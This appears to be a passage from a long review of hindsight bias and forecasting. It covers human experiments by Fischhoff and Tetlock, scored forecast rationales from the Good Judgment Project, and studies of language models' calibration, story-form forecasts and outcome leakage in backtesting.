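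In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not been told an outcome, had answered. Being told an outcome again raised the estimates, by 8.7 points. Students who were told an outcome also gave more reasons for their answers than the others, even though three of the four outcomes used for each event were false. This count of reasons is the closest Fischhoff's experiments come to measuring explanatory fluency. He suggested that knowing what happened may help people know where to look for reasons and which ones to accept.

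Hindsight can also affect the readers who rate explanations. Readers who know that a company failed will probably find an account of why it failed more convincing than they would have a year earlier. To measure explanatory fluency without this bias, a researcher could choose events that the readers don't know and mix accounts of real and invented outcomes.

### Replications and repeated results

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment on ignoring the outcome with 890 people and again found the bias, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the answers are normally distributed, then about two times in three, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more probable than a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

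Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, ran an experiment that is closer to forecasting. People read the design of a scientific study and judged how likely a result was to recur if researchers repeated the work. Some were told that the first study had produced this result, while others were asked to suppose that it had. Both groups reasoned from the same evidence, but those who knew the result were more confident that it would recur, so knowing one outcome can distort a forecast of the next. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 608 people and found this effect too, though it was smaller (0.40).

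Some attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have failed. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, concluded from their own replication that the 1975 experiment has low replicability, and Pinto found no significant difference in 2024. Blank and colleagues, whom Rubin quotes, wrote in 2026 that the generality of the bias seems to have been overestimated. Chen's samples were large enough to make a fluke unlikely, so the bias is probably real, but it may not appear in every setting.

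### Why the outcome seems obvious

Fischhoff proposed that people immediately fit an outcome into everything else they know about the event. This comes so naturally that they may not notice their view has changed. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe the process in more detail, beginning with memory. New information strengthens memories that agree with it and leaves the others inactive. In a 2005 experiment by Louie, people who learned whether a company's stock had risen or fallen thought mostly of things that fitted that outcome.

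People's memories of their own forecasts can shift in the same way. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. Someone who trusts such memories will overrate their record as a forecaster.

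Sensemaking, which let Dana and colleagues' interviewers find meaning in random answers, adds to hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs sum up the research as "the better the story, the greater the hindsight bias". A surprising outcome can also increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Dawes argued in 1993 that people looking ahead can accept that many causes may lead to many outcomes, but when they look back, they trace the one outcome that occurred to a few causes, which leaves little room for chance.

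Hindsight bias also depends on how easily people can explain the outcome. In several experiments, people who had to give two explanations for an outcome later thought it more foreseeable than did people who had to give ten. Two explanations come easily, and people mistake the ease for a sign that the outcome was likely. When the experimenters led people to attribute their ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room, the effect disappeared. This is worrying for users of language models, which can produce a tidy explanation of almost anything with no effort from the reader. But the experiments tested people who came up with their own explanations, and reading somebody else's may have a different effect.

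People can misremember their expectations as closer to the outcome without feeling that the outcome was inevitable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, yet they rated it as less inevitable and less foreseeable than they had before they knew it. Researchers who measure only one of these effects could therefore miss the bias or overstate it.

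Fischhoff thought that hindsight would make people worse at learning from the past. Each surprise tests the rules we use to anticipate events, and if we remember few surprises, we see little reason to change the rules. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". Roese and Vohs cite some evidence for this. When experimenters encouraged hindsight bias about horse races, participants became more confident and more willing to place similar bets. Investment bankers with more hindsight bias also earned less than their colleagues, although that is only a correlation. However, people who learned the true populations of some countries showed hindsight bias and also made better estimates for other countries, so the updating that produces the bias can be useful.

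### Explaining something that has not happened

Explaining an event can make it seem more probable even when there is no reason to think it occurred. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues had students read case histories of psychiatric patients and explain some later event in a patient's life, such as a suicide. Even students who knew from the start that the event was hypothetical rated it as more likely than did students who had not explained it. Derek Koehler, who reviewed this and similar research in 1991, argued that people have to treat a possibility as temporarily true in order to explain it, and that doing so affects how they see the problem, which evidence they look for and how they interpret what they find.

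This result bears more directly on forecasting than Fischhoff's because it doesn't depend on knowing an outcome. Suppose a manager asks a language model why a rival's new product will fail. The question assumes the product will fail, and working through the reasons may make the manager more confident that it will, whether or not the model knows anything useful about the product. The manager would get a fairer forecast by first asking how likely the product is to fail.

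The best-tested remedy is to explain the opposite outcome too. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, clinicians considered several possible diagnoses for a patient and then learned which was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. According to Roese and Vohs, the method has also reduced the bias in auditing, legal judgments and political analysis. Slovic and Fischhoff found that it helped people judge scientific results.

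The method can backfire if people have to think of too many alternatives. When the fifth or sixth reason is hard to find, they may decide that the alternative was never plausible, so Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three. Some alternatives can also make the actual outcome seem more inevitable by supplying a neat cause for it, as "If she had trained harder, she would have won" does for a defeat. Experts can't reliably skip the exercise. An early analysis of many studies found that they showed less hindsight bias, but a larger one in 2004 found no relation between expertise and the bias. Users can check a language model's advice in the same way, by asking it to explain the opposite outcome as well.

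### Language models that have read the outcome

A language model could show hindsight bias because it learned from text that people wrote after the outcome was known. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, with 1,000 tests per bias. They gave each model two versions of a management decision task that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias, then compared its answers. Every bias appeared in at least some models.

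*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) came closer to Fischhoff's design and used much newer models. The test had 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. For example, a woman might leave her umbrella on a bus and then either get wet or buy a new one. In one conversation, a model estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate conversation, the model read that the outcome had happened, but had to set that aside and predict from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would tend to make the second estimate higher.

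Jhang formally tested this for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last at two levels of reasoning effort. In all four cases the second estimate was lower on average, but the drop was small. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, it was at least 0.3 points for Gemini at low effort, 1.2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Sonnet and 2.4 for Gemini at high effort. Fischhoff's students had erred by 9.2 points in the other direction.

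The instruction to ignore the outcome seems to be part of the reason. When Jhang left it out but still asked the models to reconstruct a prediction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher and Gemini's at high effort were 0.9 points higher. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one also raised the shift for Gemini at high effort by about 4.5 points. The effect is small enough that the form of the question can matter as much as knowing the outcome.

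Current models may still have hindsight bias. The situations come from a public collection, so the models may have been trained on them, and Jhang could not identify the cause of the drop. The one-line situations also contain few facts to reinterpret, whereas Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkhas had a dozen. Finally, the models gave only numbers. Jhang did not test whether a model's estimate would rise after it had written three persuasive paragraphs on why the outcome occurred, which is closer to how people use these systems.

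Another experiment tested more directly whether a model can disregard what it has read, though the information was not an outcome. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave two older models 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender and compared each model's answers with those it gave when the description mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log odds, where 0 means no difference. A distance of 1.34 moves a 50% chance of "yes" to 79% or 21%.

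| What the model had to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Decide as if it did not know race and gender | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Reread the case without race and gender, and imagine never having seen the first version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Asking the models to imagine they didn't know the outcome therefore moved their answers further from those they gave when they really didn't know it. The instruction partly reduced their favouritism towards particular groups, but it also changed their answers in other ways, especially by making "yes" more likely. Jhang's results are loosely similar, because the instruction changed the estimates but did not restore the original ones.

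Unlike Fischhoff's students, a model can be asked again in a new conversation where it has never seen the information. Christian and Mazor let models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves. But when asked to decide as if they didn't know the information, GPT-4.1 used this option only 35% of the time and Qwen 8%, so users who want a blind forecast can get one more reliably by starting the new conversation themselves. A new conversation removes an outcome given in the prompt, but not one the model learned in training, which is the problem that *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) and *HindsightBench* (2026) examine.

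### Forecasts written as stories

People sometimes ask a model to write from an imagined future in which the outcome is already known. In 2024, Pham and Cunningham found that GPT-4 was good at naming award winners from just after its training cutoff when it wrote a scene of a family watching the ceremony, but did worse when they asked it directly. If this worked generally, skill at telling stories would be a way to bring out forecasting ability.

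*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared a direct and a story version of a forecasting prompt on 12 models, using 334 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus about events in the second half of 2024. In the direct version, each model considered what might raise or lower the probability, gave a range and then settled on a number. In the story version, it wrote a script set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the question. Both versions included the same news summaries. Lu told the models that the two forecasters were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the forecasters sighed over a failed prediction.

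Lu also used a second set of 130 questions and collected the news for them on the day each question opened, so that no later article could leak the answer. These are the Brier scores for six of the models, based on the median of five forecasts for each question:

| Model | First set, direct | First set, story | Second set, direct | Second set, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
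| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |

Eleven of the twelve models forecast worse with stories on the first set, and ten did on the second. The exceptions were both Qwen models. The difference was negligible for the larger one, but the smaller one improved noticeably on the second set. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet declined the most. Their scores with stories on the second set were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question.

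In story form, the two Claude models that Lu tested were far too cautious, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. This doesn't look like ordinary hindsight bias, which should make a forecaster too sure of one outcome. The story prompt also changed several things at once, including the date, the characters and the claim that they were infallible, so we can't tell which change reduced accuracy. All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. No one rated how convincing the scripts were, so we also can't tell whether the more convincing ones contained better forecasts. But most of these models forecast better from the same news when Lu simply asked for a probability, so they had the knowledge to do better than they did in their stories.

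## Do better written reasons go with better forecasts?

There is much more evidence about whether convincing reasons go with accurate forecasts in people than in language models. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in a 2005 book. Long Now (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts, while Begley, in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*, reports 82,361. The larger figure is about three times the smaller, probably because a typical forecast gave separate probabilities for three possible outcomes.

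In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, Collins notes that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field, yet were barely more accurate than someone who gave each outcome a 33% chance. They did beat Berkeley undergraduates, so their knowledge helped somewhat, but neither more experience nor forecasting within their own speciality made them more accurate. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that political experts are very good at posing questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, but not very good at forecasting.

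The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed two labels for these styles from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and hold their views more tentatively. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the foxes were significantly more accurate. Begley reports that the more the media celebrated an expert, the less accurate that expert was. According to the book's description on De Gruyter Brill's website, the media prize a single-minded determination to win ideological fights, which is closer to the hedgehog's style than the fox's.

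A hedgehog's explanations may well read better than a fox's, because a single framework makes events fit together. Hedgehogs also have the more memorable successes. Tetlock remarked in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that they would be over-represented among the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, although they do clearly worse on average. Suppose two of ten possible upheavals happen. A hedgehog who gave all ten a 90% chance predicted both, but has a Brier score of 0.65. A fox who gave each a 20% chance didn't call either one likely, but has a much better score of 0.16 (lower is better).

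But fame is only a rough stand-in for skill at explaining, and Tetlock compared people, not explanations. His results give a reason to doubt that the most persuasive experts are the best forecasters, but they don't show whether to trust the better argued of two forecasts. Testing that requires a large collection of forecasts with the reasons attached.

### Sixty patterns of reasoning

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a forecasting tournament in which people gave probabilities for world events and could add a written rationale. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the entries of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, to check whether better rationales went with more accurate forecasts across a large pool of people. Tetlock is a co-author.

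The team had written 424,764 rationales, many of them useless for this purpose. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues kept only each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words.

To allow for the difficulty of the questions, they subtracted each forecast's Brier score from the Brier score of the median of the 11 forecasts before it. If the median was 40%, the forecast was 20% and the event didn't happen, the result is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12, which means the forecaster did better than the median. They also measured each person's accuracy over a whole season, relative to others who answered the same questions. This measure covers 1,770 cases in which someone wrote usable rationales on at least ten questions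 in a season.

The researchers then described sixty patterns of reasoning in plain English and wrote down in advance whether they expected each to go with better forecasts, worse forecasts or neither. In "statistical reasoning", for example, the forecaster looks at past cases or data, perhaps to work out a base rate. In "simplification bias", the forecaster reduces a complicated situation to a simple view. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each rationale and scored each pattern 0 (absent), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (clearly present).

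To combine these marks into one composite score, Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten patterns that hardly ever appeared and fitted a regression to predict forecast accuracy from the remaining 50. They used LASSO, which shrinks all the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero, making the formula less likely to fit noise. The formula for single forecasts kept 19 patterns. The researchers fitted the formula on four-fifths of the questions and scored the rationales for the other fifth, repeating this until they had covered every question, so that no rationale's score depended on the outcome of its own question.

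The formula starts at −0.045, roughly the average forecast's result against the crowd, and adds a weighted term for each pattern. Each weight is the change in expected accuracy when a pattern is one standard deviation stronger than average. A close match between the forecast and its rationale has a weight of +0.023, and extreme confidence has a weight of −0.019. A rationale that is one standard deviation above average on both, and average on everything else, scores −0.045 + 0.023 − 0.019 = −0.041.

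The language model thus finds the cues and a fixed rule combines them, as Dawes's work on clinical judgment would recommend.

### Which reasons went with accuracy

The composite score correlated 0.19 with accuracy for single forecasts. A composite fitted the same way for forecasters over a season correlated 0.51. Older methods of text analysis, which mostly count types of words, had correlations of 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for forecasters over a season.

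Of the 23 patterns clearly related to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 went in the direction the researchers had predicted, as did 34 of the 36 clearly related to the accuracy of forecasters. More accurate forecasts tended to come with rationales that matched the stated probability, relied on checkable facts, discussed concrete circumstances and took account of the time left before the deadline. Less accurate ones tended to come with extreme confidence, gut feeling, oversimplification, vague generalities and one-sided evidence. Forecasters who looked only at the case in front of them, without asking how similar cases had turned out, were also less accurate. Contrary to expectation, people who lamented that a situation was too complex to forecast were slightly more accurate than average.

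Causal reasoning, in which the forecaster names something that will drive the outcome, appeared in 77% of the rationales, while statistical reasoning appeared in only 19%. Accounts of the past consist largely of causes, so if skill at causal explanation carried over to forecasting, causal reasoning should have had a clearly positive weight. Its weight was slightly negative in both formulas (−0.003 and −0.010). The weights take the other patterns into account, and causal reasoning on its own had no negative correlation with accuracy, so these results don't show that thinking about causes hurts. Naming a cause seems to have been too common to distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

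The individual weights need careful interpretation. Statistical reasoning had a weight of only +0.001, probably because it overlaps with other patterns. Calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a weight of +0.011, but extreme confidence, which sounds much the same, had −0.019. Some events really are almost impossible a week before the deadline, so the two weights together may distinguish justified certainty from bluster. Acknowledging conflicting considerations had no weight in either formula.

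The composite score was much better at identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. Average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. So a poor rationale is a useful warning of a weak forecast, but differences among reasonably good rationales predict little about accuracy.

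The same limit appeared when the researchers tried to improve the crowd's forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty whose rationales scored best. This did little for accuracy, especially when they combined the forecasts by taking the median, which already ignores most outliers. Choosing forecasts by the writer's past accuracy, or by the writer's average score over many rationales, helped more.

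### What a correlation of 0.19 is worth

We can convert these correlations into probabilities. If rationale quality and accuracy both follow a normal distribution, then of two forecasts picked at random, the one with the better rationale will be more accurate with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. With *r* = 0.19 that is 56%, compared with 50% by chance. When we compare two forecasters instead of two forecasts, *r* = 0.51 and the probability is 67%.

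The 56% is an average, and most of the signal comes from the worst rationales. The odds are therefore better than 56% when one of the two rationales is plainly bad, and closer to 50% when both are competent, as is usually the case for users of language models.

Luck also keeps the figure down. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The first forecaster will still get the worse Brier score three times in ten, when the event doesn't happen. Even a perfect judge of forecasts would therefore pick the forecaster with the better score only 70% of the time. So some of the gap between 56% and 100% is due to chance, and only the rest is because rationales are weak evidence. Averaging over many questions removes much of this luck, which is one reason the correlation for forecasters is so much higher.

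Another reason is that people differ in skill. The 0.19 correlation comes from thousands of forecasters, and some of it probably reflects differences between them, since better forecasters tend to write better rationales. Those differences are absent when a single model produces the forecasts being compared. A fairer comparison with a model would use rationales written by the same person, where the correlation may well be lower.

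### What human readers reward

People who read a rationale form an impression of it rather than scoring it on sixty patterns and applying a formula. In the tournament's last season, the organisers showed selected rationales to other forecasters, who rated each one's usefulness from 1 to 5. The raters had already forecast on the same questions and had a checklist of good practice that the team had refined over four seasons. They saw the rationales but not the probabilities.

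Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales. A rationale's average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. By the formula above, a reader who always chose the higher-rated of two forecasts would pick the more accurate one 52% of the time. The composite score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same rationales, so a reader who chose by that score would be right 57% of the time.

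The readers gave too much weight to length. Their ratings correlated 0.62 with the length of the rationale (the square root of its word count), but length had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). They also gave too much weight to facts, which correlated 0.64 with their ratings, although facts did go with better forecasts. And they hardly penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a poor forecast after controlling for the other patterns.

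Across the whole tournament, people who wrote longer rationales on average were somewhat better forecasters, with a correlation of 0.24. Habitually writing at length may be a sign of effort. But for single forecasts, the correlation between length and accuracy was below 0.01, so a longer rationale is no reason to prefer one forecast over another.

The readers tended to like the features that went with accuracy (a correlation of 0.45). But when Karvetski and colleagues compared the weight readers gave each feature with the weight it should have had, the correlation was only 0.06. Like the doctors in Einhorn's study, the readers noticed the right features but combined them badly.

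The readers largely shared a view of what a good rationale looks like, and that view had little to do with accuracy. Two readers of the same rationales agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.33, but each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, and averaging that many removes most of the noise. Disagreement between the readers therefore doesn't explain their poor result.

The comparison was not quite fair to the readers, though. The researchers had fitted the composite score to the outcomes of earlier seasons, but nobody had trained the readers on outcomes. The organisers also asked the readers how useful a rationale was and how well it followed the checklist, not which forecasts would be accurate. A reader can learn a lot from a rationale that leads to a wrong forecast.

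### A second group of forecasters

Human readers did better in a newer dataset. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment with 3,143 forecasters and 24 questions about quantities. People gave a range of values for each quantity instead of a probability. Others then rated each rationale by how much it helped them update their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues applied their existing formulas, without refitting, to 42,809 of these rationales.

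For single forecasts, the human ratings were now slightly better than the composite score. The table gives each correlation with accuracy and, in brackets, the chance that the higher-rated of two is the more accurate:

| Sample | Composite score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 (57%) | 0.07 (52%) |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 (67%) | 0.40 (63%) |
| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | 0.16 (55%) | 0.19 (56%) |
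| 2025 experiment, forecasters | 0.46 (65%) | 0.33 (61%) |

The tournament rows cover only rationales with human ratings. Only 141 forecasters had enough of these rationales, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.40 could be chance.

Readers still favoured longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and rating. But their ratings also separated good forecasts from average ones, which the composite score hardly did. Perhaps "Did this help you?" is a better question than "Does this follow the checklist?" because it makes readers consider the answer as well as the form. The choice of forecasting questions may also have mattered. With only 24, a few surprising outcomes could raise or lower either correlation, however many rationales there were. The poor performance of human readers in the tournament therefore doesn't hold everywhere, but in both datasets their ratings were little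 better than chance at choosing between two individual forecasts.

### Reasons against a track record

Anyone who has to choose between forecasters would normally look at their past results. Karvetski and colleagues compared this with the composite score in 990 cases, using one season of the tournament to predict the next:

| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of forecasters |
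|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Composite score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

(The measure of forecasters' accuracy here also depends on how many questions they answered, so the 0.55 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.51.)

A track record is clearly the best basis for choosing a forecaster. It identifies the better of two people about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the composite score. The composite score has a small advantage for judging a single forecast, because it uses information about that forecast. It is also available immediately, while a track record takes months to build, so scoring a new forecaster's written reasons is better than having no measure at all. There is less reason to rely on the composite score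 for language models, because a model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon and have a track record as soon as the outcomes are known.

### What the scoring model knew

GPT-4o had an advantage over the tournament's human readers because it saw the probability as well as the reasons. This matters a lot when inferring good forecasts from good reasons. The pattern with the largest positive weight, a match between forecast and rationale, can't be scored without the probability, and scores for other patterns may also depend on it. If someone gives a 95% chance of war next month and adds two sentences about rising tension, the number alone suggests a bad forecast. A scorer who sees that number may find more overconfidence and oversimplification in the two sentences than a reader who doesn't.

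Karvetski and colleagues tried six changes to GPT-4o's instructions, such as shuffling the patterns or asking for two levels instead of three, but none of them hid the probability. Their study therefore doesn't show how much of the 0.19 comes from the reasons and how much from the probability. One simple test would be to score the same rationales with the probability removed. Another would be to measure how well the probability alone predicts accuracy, and whether adding the composite score improves the prediction.

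Leakage is another possible problem. The tournament ended in 2015, so GPT-4o could have known the outcomes, and might have judged the reasons more kindly when the forecast was right. Here the second dataset is reassuring. Its questions resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's training cutoff in October 2023, and the correlations were only a little lower. (It doesn't settle the first problem, because GPT-4o again saw the forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues don't report whether the human raters in that experiment saw them.)

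The results were similar when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring instead of GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.54. But they depended heavily on scoring all sixty patterns together. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time, it marked 497 out of 500 rationales as clearly failing to match their forecasts. Someone who pastes a forecast into a chat assistant and asks whether the reasons support the number could get an equally uninformative answer.

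### Better reasons without better forecasts

All these results are correlations, so they don't show whether improving the reasons would improve the forecast. The tournament partly tested this in its last three seasons, when the organisers randomly assigned some newcomers to a short course in probability that taught them to use base rates and avoid common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 people who took the course with 199 who had no training.

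The course led people to write longer rationales, at 42.5 words on average against 29.0, with more statistical reasoning and more facts even after adjusting for length. But the two groups were almost equally accurate, with scores of −0.12 and −0.13. The trained group looked better in one season, which fits earlier research on the tournament, but the difference could have been chance. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, it shows that rationales can gain features of good reasoning without forecasts becoming noticeably more accurate.

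That is a particular concern with language models. The patterns are useful signs because most people don't write with them in mind. A person who cites a base rate has usually looked for one, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of forecasting advice and can add a base rate, a counter-argument and a sentence about the deadline to any forecast on request. If developers train it on the preferences of readers like those in the tournament, it may also learn to write at length. The formula might then give every rationale a good score, which wouldn't help the user decide which forecast to believe.

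### Rationales written by language models

People wrote every rationale in Karvetski and colleagues' study. A brief search found no study of whether features of a model's written reasons predict which of its forecasts will be accurate. The closest evidence comes from two studies that collected forecasts and rationales from models for other purposes.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison between models. The researchers had models forecast events from a prediction market, where people bet on real outcomes, and used another language model to grade the reasoning from 1 to 5. The grades covered the choice of sources, the use of evidence, the quality of the argument, its fit with the forecast and the treatment of uncertainty. People also graded 170 of the same forecasts without knowing the grading model's scores, and their scores were within half a point of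 the model's on average.

| Model | Average grade for reasoning | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The models with the best and worst grades also made the best and worst forecasts, but Gemini had the second-best grade and the second-worst Brier score. The rank correlation is 0.7, though with only five models, about one random ordering in nine would give a correlation at least that high. All five models are also much less capable than those now in use.

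Even a stronger correlation would be hard to interpret, because GPT-5 was generally a much more capable model than Llama 4 Scout. The models also saw current market prices, which alone had a Brier score of 0.187, better than four of the five models. A model could therefore forecast fairly well by repeating the price, whatever reasons it gave. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar point about models that predict people's choices, arguing that a plausible rationale is evidence that a model can generate rationales and that crediting it with more requires separate evidence. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* also warns against assuming that a model's stated reasons produced its forecast.

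*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a within-source comparison. Seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff, with a short rationale for each forecast. The researchers had another model label 1,456 of the rationales by the kinds of evidence they mentioned, such as injuries or betting odds. They used the labels to compare forecasts made with and without web search, not to find out which rationales went with accurate forecasts.

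With web search, rationales mentioned a team's recent form 68 percentage points more often, betting odds 60 points more often and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often. They would have looked far better informed to most readers. The forecasts did improve, but only a little compared with the change in the writing. The Brier score improved from 0.535 to 0.512, while giving all three results an equal chance scores 0.667.

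Differences in style between the models were even less informative about accuracy. GPT-5.5 cited the most current evidence and Grok 4.3 wrote the shortest rationales, but their Brier scores were 0.500 and 0.511 when they forecast shortly before kickoff with web search. The seven models' probabilities for the same match had an average correlation of 0.94. With forecasts that similar, there is hardly any difference in accuracy for the quality of the rationales to predict. The models also shared mistakes. For example, all seven picked Portugal to win a group that Colombia won, under every combination of settings.

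The overall confidence each model gave in its forecast, separate from the probabilities, did track accuracy. The result the model rated most likely came true 50% of the time in the lowest-confidence group of forecasts and 73% of the time in the highest. But confidence mostly separates easy matches from hard ones. It can help a user decide which of a model's forecasts to rely on, but not necessarily how to choose between two conflicting forecasts of the same match.

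Schröder and colleagues have published their forecasts, rationales and results, so other researchers could now run the missing test. They would hide the probabilities, have readers rate the reasons, and check whether, of two forecasts for the same match, the one with the higher-rated reasons was more accurate. One World Cup probably has too few matches for a clear answer, given how closely the models agreed, but the project is designed to keep collecting forecasts for matches in the major football leagues.

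## Model accuracy before and after the training cutoff

The seven football models gave their forecasts before kickoff, so they couldn't have recalled the results. Many researchers instead run backtests, in which they give a model a past date, ask it about events that followed and score the answers immediately. But if those events came before the model's training cutoff, a good score may only mean that the model recalls the outcomes from its training text.

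### How later text gives away the outcome

A text can reveal an outcome without stating it. Suppose the question is whether shareholders will approve a merger in March. Articles from the following summer may never mention the vote, but they use the merged company's name and quote its new chief executive. A model trained on them will assign approval a high probability. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) describe the later state of the world as a common cause of both the outcome and the later text. Removing every page that contains the question wouldn't remove this leakage.

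Even slight leakage of the outcome improves the Brier score a lot. In Zhang and Stadie's formula, leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, which multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². For example, a forecast of 40%, made without leakage for an event that happened, scores 0.36. Leakage that moves it halfway to certainty, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09, which gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing the outcome.

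To measure the effect of leakage, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that the documents stated the outcomes for only one of them. The copies did about equally well on questions that had no documents. With one document per question, the informed copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01, with sixteen by about 0.04, and with sixty-four by 0.063. The improvement was largest on the questions that the other copy got most wrong, so leakage hides a model's worst forecasts more than its other forecasts.

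### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this on nine models with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. (The paper gives the number of questions as both 470 and 477.) The instruction told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The models had to simulate ignorance only on the earlier questions, which resolved before any of their training cutoffs. The later questions resolved after all the cutoffs, so the models did not know the outcomes.

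The researchers defined the gap as the average Brier score on the later questions minus the average on the earlier ones. If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the gap would be about zero. The instruction closed 48% of the original gap. Fischhoff's students had similar trouble setting aside an outcome they had read. The remaining gap was 0.111 for politics and 0.010 for business, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars far more than company results.

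Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made little further difference. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their gap was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other six, although they did well on the later questions. With so few models, we can't tell whether reasoning training caused the larger gap or these three retained more about past events.

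### Harder questions or lost recall?

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* gives several reasons to doubt that the models did worse on the later questions just because those questions were harder. The simplest is a comparison with people. In the first two weeks after each question opened, human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so they found the two sets about equally hard. The models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. (These seem to be scores without the instruction, because the gap between them is larger than the gaps that remained with the instruction.)

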